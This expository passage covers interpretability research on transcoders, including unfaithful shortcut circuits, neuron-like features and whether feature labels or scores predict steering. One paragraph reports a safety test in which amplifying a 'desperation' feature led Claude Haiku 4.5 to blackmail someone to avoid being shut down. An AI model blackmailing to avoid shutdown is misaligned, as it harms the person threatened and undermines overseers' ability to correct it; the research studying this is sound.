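Nobody knows the true mechanism of the language models and image generators discussed so far, so researchers can check whether a graph predicts the effects of an intervention but can't compare the graph with the mechanism itself. They can make that comparison for a network built by hand, because whoever sets the weights knows exactly which steps the network performs.

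In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network with a known mechanism and trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on it. The CLT reproduced every value the network computed, but it learned the wrong circuit.

### A two-step circuit reduced to one step

The network computes the logical formula (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There is no attention, only two MLP layers. The first has four neurons:

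$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. So either e or f equals 1 when a and b differ, and either g or h equals 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, the first layer computes e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and h is also 1. Both f and g are −3 before the ReLU, which sets them to 0. The second layer then computes i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means "true". If c changes to 1, it no longer differs from d, so h drops to 0 and i is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

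The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. The first-layer features wrote the intermediate values e to h and also wrote the final answer i directly. The CLT used only eight features, which formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the formula is true. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values.

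One feature can recognise a whole combination without any intermediate step. Suppose a feature's encoder direction is (1, −1, −1, 1). The dot product is 4 on the input above and 2 or less on each of the other 15 inputs, so a threshold of 3 makes the feature active on that input alone. Four such features are enough to reproduce i on all 16 inputs.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network recovered the real circuit. Their second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, and were active only when the formula was true.

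Intervening on the original network shows which account is right. Deleting e after the first layer leaves the second-layer neuron with only h, so i falls from 1 to 0. In the CLT, the same deletion changes nothing, because the feature that writes i has already read a, b, c and d. Lange and colleagues cut the connection between the two layers and found that the network no longer worked, as its design implies.

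The more usual test, ablating one of the CLT's own features, could easily miss the error. Suppose for simplicity that the feature for the input above writes e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer and i = 1 to the second. The result then depends on where the clamped range ends:

| Intervention | i in the original network | i according to the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Feature ablated in both layers | 0 | 0 |
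| Feature ablated in the first layer only | 0 | 1 |

In the second row the researcher subtracts i by hand, so the two columns agree automatically. The second-layer neuron can respond to the loss of e and h only in the last row, which is also the only row where the columns differ. A researcher who tried both ranges and checked only whether the answer disappeared would see it disappear each time, and would probably count the one-step circuit as confirmed.

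### Why the shortcut is cheap

CLTs are meant to skip some steps. Several consecutive layers may all add to the same feature, acting like one large MLP, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. A graph is easier to read if it shows that feature only once. In the XOR network, the first layer instead writes values that the second layer transforms into a new one. A CLT can represent both cases with a single feature that writes to two layers.

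Its training objective doesn't favour the correct one. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The vector $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ joins all the feature's decoder vectors end to end, and the penalty depends on its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The tanh function also levels off, so for a strongly active feature the extra layers cost even less. In a CLT that simply keeps a fixed number of top features, they cost nothing.

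One objection is that shallow circuits usually need far more units than deeper ones, which should push the CLT towards the true steps. A lookup table for the true cases needs only four entries with two XORs, but it would need 1,024 with ten XORs joined by AND, where the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger networks. They still expect some collapse, because early features have to be active anyway and can take on later work with little added penalty.

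The fix they consider most promising is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 2. They had not tried it, but one reader who did, while training CLTs for Qwen-3 models, saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would cut the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit might prevent the longest jumps, but it wouldn't have helped in the XOR network, where the skipped step is in the next layer.

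### Whether it matters when the outputs agree

Some readers questioned whether the CLT had failed. One argued that a one-layer network can compute this formula, so a one-layer account that always gives the right answer might be good enough. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps.

Another reader suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1, reasoning that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. For example, scaling the earlier input to 80% gives a = 0.8, b = −0.8, c = −0.8 and d = 0.8. In the original network, the formulas above then give 0.6 for both e and h, so i is 0.2. The lookup feature described above has a dot product of 3.2, which still exceeds its threshold of 3. If it writes 1 when the dot product is 4, it now writes 0.8, four times the true value.

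The researchers liked the suggestion but didn't accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two networks could give the same correct product for every pair of numbers but use different circuits, one for repeated addition and the other for the method taught in school.

Anyone who uses a graph to decide where to intervene needs it to get the steps right as well as the answer. An intervention changes a value in the middle of the computation, and the two multiplying networks would respond differently to that change even though they give the same output for every input. The readers' view is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs.

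### A memorised data point

Per-layer transcoders aren't immune to this problem. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a single layer that computes absolute values. Each output is

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

so every input has its own pair of neurons and no input affects another's output. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution easily. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear over and over in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises this input as a whole and writes the whole answer.

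The sparsity penalty again favours the memorising feature, because that feature handles the repeated input alone, while the real mechanism needs three active features. Olah found that memorisation depends on how often the input repeats multiplied by how strongly training rewards sparsity. A transcoder may also memorise an input because the original network did, in which case the feature is correct, but here the original network does not treat the repeated input differently from other inputs.

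Suppose the memorising feature writes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it writes 1, 1 and 1, exactly as it should. Now lower x₁ to 0.9. The original network's outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature writes 0.9 to all three. The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two tables are

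$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorised}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

As a remedy, Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians for a large network would take an enormous amount of compute, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average, up to a constant. In the toy network, this removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three affected inputs stayed slightly rotated from their correct directions.

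The remedy has weaknesses, and Olah presents the note as preliminary. A transcoder can get around this remedy by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large derivatives. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the original network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian contains one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the others, and a good transcoder should ignore the small components.

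Olah also suggests there is some reason for optimism, because each transcoder has to predict the real residual stream after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every operation would probably have to be the same program. The XOR network is a counterexample for CLTs, since its CLT matched the output of both layers. The constraint is weaker when a feature can write to a later layer without reading that layer's input. Matching Jacobians layer by layer would presumably detect the XOR shortcut, because the real second layer responds to e and h and the CLT's version doesn't, but Olah reports results only for absolute values.

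### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody can check a CLT for a language model against a known circuit, so Lange and colleagues tested predictions of their theory instead. If CLTs push computation into early features, early layers should have unusually many active features. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small under matched conditions. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar across layers, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect the network's own activations.

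They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT, public PLTs and several dozen prompts, including licence texts, news and handwritten sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive edges by layer. The total rose steadily with depth when they used PLTs, but came almost entirely from the first two layers when they used the CLT.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit if the network really does compute many features early and then keeps amplifying them, because a CLT should then place those features early. The Gemma comparison is also less controlled than the one for GPT-2, because different teams trained the two dictionaries. The researchers call the evidence indirect.

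### The MIT licence

The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a short software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the network assigns "sell" a probability close to 1. The two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations of how it makes this prediction.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they single out "sell". On this account, the network applies its ordinary grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text.

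The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. These features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. This looks like pure memorisation. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group.

They then checked that the missing features respond to more than the licence. The features were active where expected in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and were active in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them at a strength of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on a made-up licence shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

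The interventions show that these directions control verb form in the original network, even in text it can't have memorised. They are weaker evidence about the circuit. The two features named in the steering experiment are in layers 22 and 25, the last layer. A feature in layer 25 acts on the output with no MLP after it, so steering it would probably change the verb form even if the network normally reached "sell" by another route. A better test of the PLT's account would be to suppress the earlier features that detect the verb list and check whether the original MLPs then write less in the present-tense direction.

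One reader thought the case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the training objective encourages such omissions, though one case isn't enough to distinguish a systematic bias from an accident. They also grant that the CLT could be right about the licence and that the intermediate structure in the PLTs could be spurious. They were suspicious of the CLT because they had often failed to reproduce PLT results with CLTs. They had also expected CLT features to be easier to steer, since a CLT represents each concept once instead of in many layers, but often found them harder.

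### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar discrepancy in their 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, all of these collapse into features in layer 1.

Part of this is a real simplification. The residual stream grows as it passes through the network, so normalization shrinks everything in it by a larger factor at later layers. For a later layer to be able to read "Copenhagen", the network has to keep writing it more strongly. A reader of the graph gains little from seeing this at every layer. Also, if the dictionary is missing one feature in a chain of repeated features, nobody can trace the path back past the gap.

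Besides repeating, the Copenhagen features in the PLT graph activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the same thing happens in the original network, the CLT is unfaithful to it. They compare only the two graphs here, so they don't establish whether it does. A straightforward test would be to suppress the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original network and check whether the Copenhagen features in later layers weaken. The PLT graph implies that they would weaken, but the CLT graph contains no path for this effect.

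### Features that copy neurons

A CLT and a PLT are both only approximations, so even if they agreed, that wouldn't prove either right. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoder features with neurons, which certainly exist in the original network.

The networks they study have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input:

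$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} x, \qquad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} x$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to one input direction, roughly $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} + W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when the activation is positive and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)} - W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ when it is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two candidate features, one for each sign. A transcoder feature is a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions match those of the same neuron with cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

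All 13 open transcoders examined, which cover models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, contain such features. These features are a minority of each dictionary but are active far more often than the others. Two-thirds of the way through the four Gemma 3 models, they account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. The figures depend on the cutoff and the layers. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each network, the share ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in early layers.

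To find out which features imitate the MLP's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. A transcoder's Jacobian on a given input is a sum over its active features,

$$J_{\text{transcoder}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the encoder and decoder directions. This makes it easy to split the sum into neuron features and the rest. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached about the same figure, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the late layers of the larger Gemma 3 models, apart from the last few layers.

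A similarity as low as 0.3 is to be expected, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce the derivatives of thousands of neurons. Olah's point about superposition suggests that this shouldn't be the goal. A fairer baseline is the same number of the MLP's most active neurons, which score 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers. The figure also doesn't conflict with the similarity of about 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues measured one layer after a perturbation, because their measurement included whatever the residual stream carries forward on its own.

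The small contribution of the other features is harder to explain away. They help the transcoder reconstruct the MLP's output, but they hardly reflect how that output responds to small changes in the input. Tests of whole replacement models support the same conclusion. Shabalin and Piotrowski built one by keeping only the strongest neurons and adding a trained linear correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with a transcoder, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. In most of their TopK transcoders, most of the features that reappear after training from a different random start are also neuron features, but in their JumpReLU transcoders most of the recurring features match no neuron.

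The remaining features can still be meaningful. Many respond to specific two-word phrases, such as "social security", that no neuron picks out. In a case study of the Russian word for "red", two features that responded only to "red" were approximate combinations of a few neurons, each of which also responds to other things. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original network represents such concepts.

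### Steering with the remaining features

A transcoder feature implies that when the input points along its encoder direction, the MLP writes along its decoder direction. If a feature matches a neuron, both directions have a counterpart in the original network. For the other features, the low Jacobian agreement suggests that the MLP often doesn't connect that input to that output as the feature implies.

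Steering doesn't test whether the MLP would write the decoder direction in response to the encoder's input. Adding that direction to the residual stream shows only how later layers respond to it, and they may respond strongly even if the MLP would never have written it. A successful steering experiment with one of these features therefore supports the edges leading out of it in the graph, but provides little evidence about the edges leading in. Testing the incoming edges requires changing an earlier feature and measuring whether the original MLP's output moves along the decoder direction. Reading the feature's own encoder isn't enough, because direct edges are almost certain to pass that test.

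One of the case studies includes interventions on behaviour. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to 0 cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. In one public transcoder they found 87, of which 63 closely matched the neurons' decoder directions and 24 matched them less well. They then removed the features' contributions from the original MLP's output:

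| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. The table doesn't quite support this. Removing the 24 features has no visible effect while the 63 are in place, but once the 63 are gone, it lowers accuracy by another 45 percentage points. Perhaps each group compensates when the other is removed. A more mundane explanation is that the 24 write in similar directions to the addition neurons, so removing them as well just subtracts more of what those neurons wrote. Reversing the 63 close matches, which also subtracts more, lowered accuracy to 43.7%. Either way, ablating a group on its own was not enough to show that it was irrelevant.

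Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Features that write more of their output to later layers tend to have encoders that look less like those of any neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. One would expect this if the long-range connections were shortcuts like the one in the XOR network. However, a feature that several layers really do compute together might not match any single neuron either, so the result can't distinguish between the two cases.

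The larger gap is between derivatives, which describe the effect of a very small change, and interventions such as ablation or reversal, which can move a network a long way. Suppose a transcoder represents the absolute-value function with one feature, ReLU(x). At x = 0.2, its output and derivative are both correct, but if an intervention moves x to −0.5, the original network outputs 0.5 and the transcoder outputs 0. Conversely, many narrow features can together follow a curve closely over a long stretch and still have the wrong slope at most points, so a low Jacobian score doesn't prove that a feature will predict large interventions badly.

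Shabalin and Piotrowski list this among their limitations, because they measured only derivatives apart from a few case studies. A direct test would be to ablate every feature from their existing graphs in the original network, and compare how well the graphs' predictions hold for neuron features and for other features. If the predictions were much worse for the other features, researchers could tell in advance which parts of a graph to distrust.

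## Whether a feature's label or score predicts what steering it does

Ablating every feature in a graph takes many runs of the network, so researchers more often pick a single dictionary feature and make a causal claim about it. They pick it because its label fits the behaviour they are studying or because it ranks highest on some score. Whether that claim holds depends on what the label or score measures.

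### What the usual labels describe

A label usually draws on two kinds of evidence. One is the feature's top activating examples, the snippets of text on which it is most active. A person or a language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to coffee". The other is the list of output tokens that the feature promotes most. To find them, researchers use a technique called the logit lens, which treats the feature as if it wrote straight to the output:

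$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}(d)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder direction, norm is the network's last normalization step, and $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the logits.

The activating examples describe when a feature is active, and the promoted tokens describe its direct effect on the output. Neither describes its indirect effect through later features that respond to its decoder direction. Suppose two features each add 0.2 to the logit of "green" directly. One also excites a later feature that adds 3 to the same logit, while the other excites only features that don't affect it. The two could have identical promoted tokens, but ablating the first would change the logit sixteen times as much.

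Some labels are also inaccurate. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, amplified SAE features for simple topics in small open language models. A feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans and coffee beans, so amplifying it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. They also made edits for the same topics with the logit lens, by raising the score of the topic's token and converting the change back into an activation. The SAE and logit lens edits were nearly perpendicular, even when both succeeded.

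### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that look alike but act differently, in *Circuits Updates*, informal notes that Anthropic published in May 2026. They asked a language model to name the colour of grass in one word. Several cross-layer transcoder features for green were active, including two in similar middle layers, Feature A and Feature B. Both had activating examples from code that mentions green, and nearly all their promoted tokens were words for green. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A had no effect.

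The difference showed up in their connections to later features. Goel and colleagues found these by ranking the weights between features, after adjusting each weight for how the two features are active together on real text. Without that adjustment, a later feature could rank highly even if it is never active in the same context as A or B. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours, while Feature B connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes saying "green".

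This suggested a prompt on which Feature A should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The first experiment had therefore shown only that Feature A plays no part in naming the colour of grass, not that it is inert. For a complete reversal, inhibiting Feature B would also have to leave the hex code unchanged, but the researchers don't mention whether it does.

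To see whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group have similar labels, but only one of them changes the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. In one group, from a question about the colour of a sapphire, inhibiting the feature for naming the colour blue changes the answer, but inhibiting the feature for red, green and blue as a set or the one for colours in general does not.

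They then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. If the correct feature comes in place $k$ out of $n$, its normalized rank is

$$r = \frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

A score of 0 means the correct feature came first, and 1 means it came last. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the group.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
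|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
| Examples, promoted tokens and later features | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average place of 2.4, and a score of 0.355 corresponds to 2.1. Guessing would give 2.5. Even with all the information, the model was much closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

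The sample is also very small. There are only ten groups, although Opus ranked each one several times with the features in different orders. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group would lower the average by about 0.1, as much as the whole improvement. The labels were also bound to do badly because the researchers chose features with similar labels. So the scores don't show how useful labels are for choosing among ordinary features, which mostly look quite different from each other.

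Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of several features related to desperation connected to later features that suggest acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and its label gave no reason to prefer it over the others. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect.

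### Features that respond and features that act

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "output feature" for a feature that causes some easily described property of the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned the idea into two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most according to the logit lens.

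The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature strongly while the network reads "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculate

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the network almost certain to produce one of its promoted tokens.

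In Gemma-2-2B, a layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost 0. Moderate steering has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the network repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produces fluent sentences about hair.

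Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In a random sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but output scores near 0, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. Features in the layers between, where one would expect many of a circuit's intermediate steps, mostly scored low on both.

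A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. The "primary" feature does so through later parts of the network, which respond as if the word were there. The score doesn't capture this effect because it covers only the promoted tokens. It is therefore useful for choosing a feature to produce text about hair, but unreliable for deciding which features belong in a circuit.

A feature's output score helps predict what steering it does. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of promoted tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing features at random made no significant difference. This is a lenient test, because the score and the measure of success both count the same 20 tokens.

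They also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published results for SAEs, but the filter accounts for only part of it:

| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
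| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the other methods' averages include those concepts.

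A natural remedy is to label features by their effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes, or on the tokens that become more likely when it is amplified, captured its causal effect better than those based on activating examples. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best, as Goel and colleagues also found.

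A feature's label may hold only at the steering strength used to check it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature made the disclaimers disappear. At one strength, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

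### Interpretable dictionaries and useful ones

If labels predicted effects well, dictionaries whose features are easier to label should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three language models. Their interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

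The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of all pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54. There was no clear relationship among SAEs with more than 500 active features per token.

Wang and colleagues then selected features with a score that does not use labels. They amplified each feature and measured how much the average log-probability of the network's top next-token candidates changed. The features with the largest changes steered better than those with the highest output scores, by 13% to 41% depending on the model. Part of this advantage may arise because the team tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the subset that steered best.

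They also report almost no correlation (−0.069) between an SAE's interpretability and how much it gained from this selection, and conclude that interpretability and usefulness are no longer linked among the best steering features. That doesn't follow, because the gain is a percentage of the SAE's original steering score. If interpretable SAEs start out better and every SAE gains by a similar percentage, the interpretable ones will still be better afterwards.

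### Scores based on ordinary prompts

Instead of reading labels, many researchers run a network on a large set of prompts, record each feature's activation, and rank features by how closely the activations track the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, a study from October 2026, tested whether such scores predict what happens when someone changes the feature. They used one SAE for each of four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B) and tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and completing patterns. The behaviour in each case is the log-probability of the correct answer. They examined five scores:

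- the correlation between a feature's activation and the log-probability
- a rank test comparing activations on prompts with high and low log-probabilities
- the difference in average activation between those two groups of prompts
- a regression coefficient, which is the slope of a line fitted to the log-probability against how far the activations at the last token point along the feature's decoder direction
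- FDFI, a measure of importance designed for features that are correlated with each other

They compared these with attribution, the average derivative of the log-probability along the feature's decoder direction. Computing attribution takes one backward pass per prompt through the original network, whereas the influence scores in an attribution graph come from the replacement model.

To measure the true effect, they pushed the activation at the last token a small distance $\varepsilon$ in each direction and calculated

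$$T = \frac{F(h+\varepsilon d) - F(h-\varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $F$ is the log-probability, $h$ is the activation and $d$ is the decoder direction. The distance was a quarter of the standard deviation seen among similar prompts.

The test used the ten features with the largest regression coefficients for each task, which gave 380 feature-task pairs across the four models. The typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect, depending on the model. The coefficients had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of pairs. Attribution had the right sign in all 380 pairs and almost exactly the right size.

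Both parts of this result are less striking than they look. The pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a derivative is by definition accurate for a small enough push. The coefficients came from small groups of prompts and were very noisy. Guo and colleagues simulated coefficients that differed from the attributions only by noise. The typical simulated coefficient was about 33 to 100 times too large, and nearly half had the wrong sign. The observed gap, a factor of 130 to 400, is larger than the simulated one in every model, so noise doesn't explain all of it, but it does explain a good part. The best evidence about signs comes from the 80 pairs in which both numbers differed significantly from zero, 22 of which had opposite signs.

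### Why a slope can fail where a derivative succeeds

Guo and colleagues give small examples in which the regression has no noise at all and still fails.

Suppose a feature's value is always −1 or 1 on ordinary prompts, and the output is the cube of that value. A line fitted to data from these prompts passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1. But the curve $x^3$ has a slope of 3 at both points, so steering the feature slightly away from either value changes the output about three times as much as the line predicts.

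Suppose two features always have the same value, and only the second affects the output. A regression on the first gives a slope of 1, because the output rises whenever the first feature does. But steering the first feature alone doesn't change the output, and the derivative is correctly 0. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix the regression, because the two features would still have equal values. SAEs often split one concept among several features that tend to be active together, so this situation is probably common. In the 380 pairs, the errors from curvature and from correlated activations were each typically 40% to 73% as large as the coefficient itself.

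The regression is also poorly suited to predicting ablations, because it uses only the last token of the prompt, while ablating a feature removes it wherever it is active. If the feature is active only on earlier tokens, the regression predicts no change. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, predictions from the derivative had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, so many of the regression's errors were failures to predict any effect.

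Another of their examples can show how the derivative itself gives a wrong estimate. A feature is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is $x^2/4$, which is 0 or 1. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts, an average drop of 0.5. The regression line has a slope of 0.5 and the feature's average value is 1, so the regression predicts exactly 0.5. The derivative at $x = 2$ is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a drop of 2 on half the prompts, or 1 on average. This is twice the actual drop because the curve flattens as $x$ approaches 0.

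### Larger steps and the choice of features

Practical steering uses much larger pushes than a quarter of a standard deviation. At ten standard deviations, attribution still had the right sign for 379 of the 380 pairs. Guo and colleagues also tried pushes equal to the feature's maximum activation on their test prompts, and to five times that maximum.

| Features with the largest coefficients | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
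|---|---|---|
| Pairs where attribution is off by more than half | 7–15% | 39–60% |
| Pushes that change the first token of the answer | 2–7% | 15–34% |

Across the four models, attribution had the right sign in 93% to 98% of pairs at one maximum activation, compared with 50% to 76% for the regression coefficient. At five maximum activations, attribution's estimates of size were often badly wrong, though usually still closer than the coefficient's. These figures may overstate attribution's accuracy, since $T$ averages a push in each direction, which cancels some of the curvature. This cancellation doesn't happen when someone steers a feature in only one direction.

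Choosing a feature mostly requires ranking the candidates correctly. Guo and colleagues counted how often each score ranked the feature with the largest measured effect first across 28 combinations of model and task. They compared only features that FDFI had already selected.

| Ranked by | One standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI | 4 of 28 | 3 | 2 |
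| Regression coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The two scores based on ordinary prompts did no better than chance at any steering strength. Attribution found the right feature in every case when steering was weak and in more than half the cases when the strength equaled the maximum activation, but it lost most of its advantage at five times that strength.

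A separate test used each score to choose a set of up to ten features, then ablated the set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, the rank test or the regression coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

A feature can rank high and still have little effect on the output when ablated. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranks first changes this to 35.3%. Ablating the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 40.3%, even though this changes the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI.

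### Scores that carry some information

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that, across several steering methods and tasks, picking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best selection method.

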